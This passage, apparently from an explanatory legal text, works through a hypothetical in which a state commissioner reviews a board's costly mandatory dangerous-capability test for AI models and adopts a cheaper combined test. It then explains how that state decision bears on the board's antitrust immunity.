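3. A university laboratory's results from running the $10 million test and a $500,000 test on 20 models with known dangerous abilities. The expensive test caught 19 of them, and the cheap one caught 18.
4. Financial information from 14 companies that sell advanced models or want to. Five could afford a $10 million test, and 11 could afford a $2 million one.
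5. Public comments, including a startup's objections, and the board's replies.
6. The commissioner's questions to the developers and their answers, with trade secrets in a sealed appendix.
7. A report by an engineer on the commissioner's staff, who has no financial ties to any of the companies.

In the written finding, the commissioner agrees with the board that the danger is real and that the state's policy justifies a mandatory test. The $500,000 test isn't enough by itself, because it missed one model that the expensive test caught, and that model could help somebody make a biological weapon. But when the laboratory added a $1.5 million biology module to the $500,000 test, the combination caught the same 19 models as the expensive test. The commissioner rejects the board's argument that only its own test gave comparable results for different companies' models, because the laboratory got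 consistent results when it repeated the cheaper combination.

The commissioner therefore changes the rule to require the $2 million combination, and signs and dates the decision before the rule takes effect. Three of the 14 companies still can't afford it. In the finding, the commissioner acknowledges this and gives reasons for considering the risk of biological weapons serious enough to exclude those companies.

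If the evidence had shown that the $10 million test caught dangerous models the cheaper combination missed, the commissioner could also have approved that test, and the board would have kept its immunity. A court deciding on immunity would ask whether the state itself had made the choice, not whether it had chosen the best test. But if the commissioner had collected all seven items and then let the 90 days run out, the rule would have taken effect without a decision by the state.
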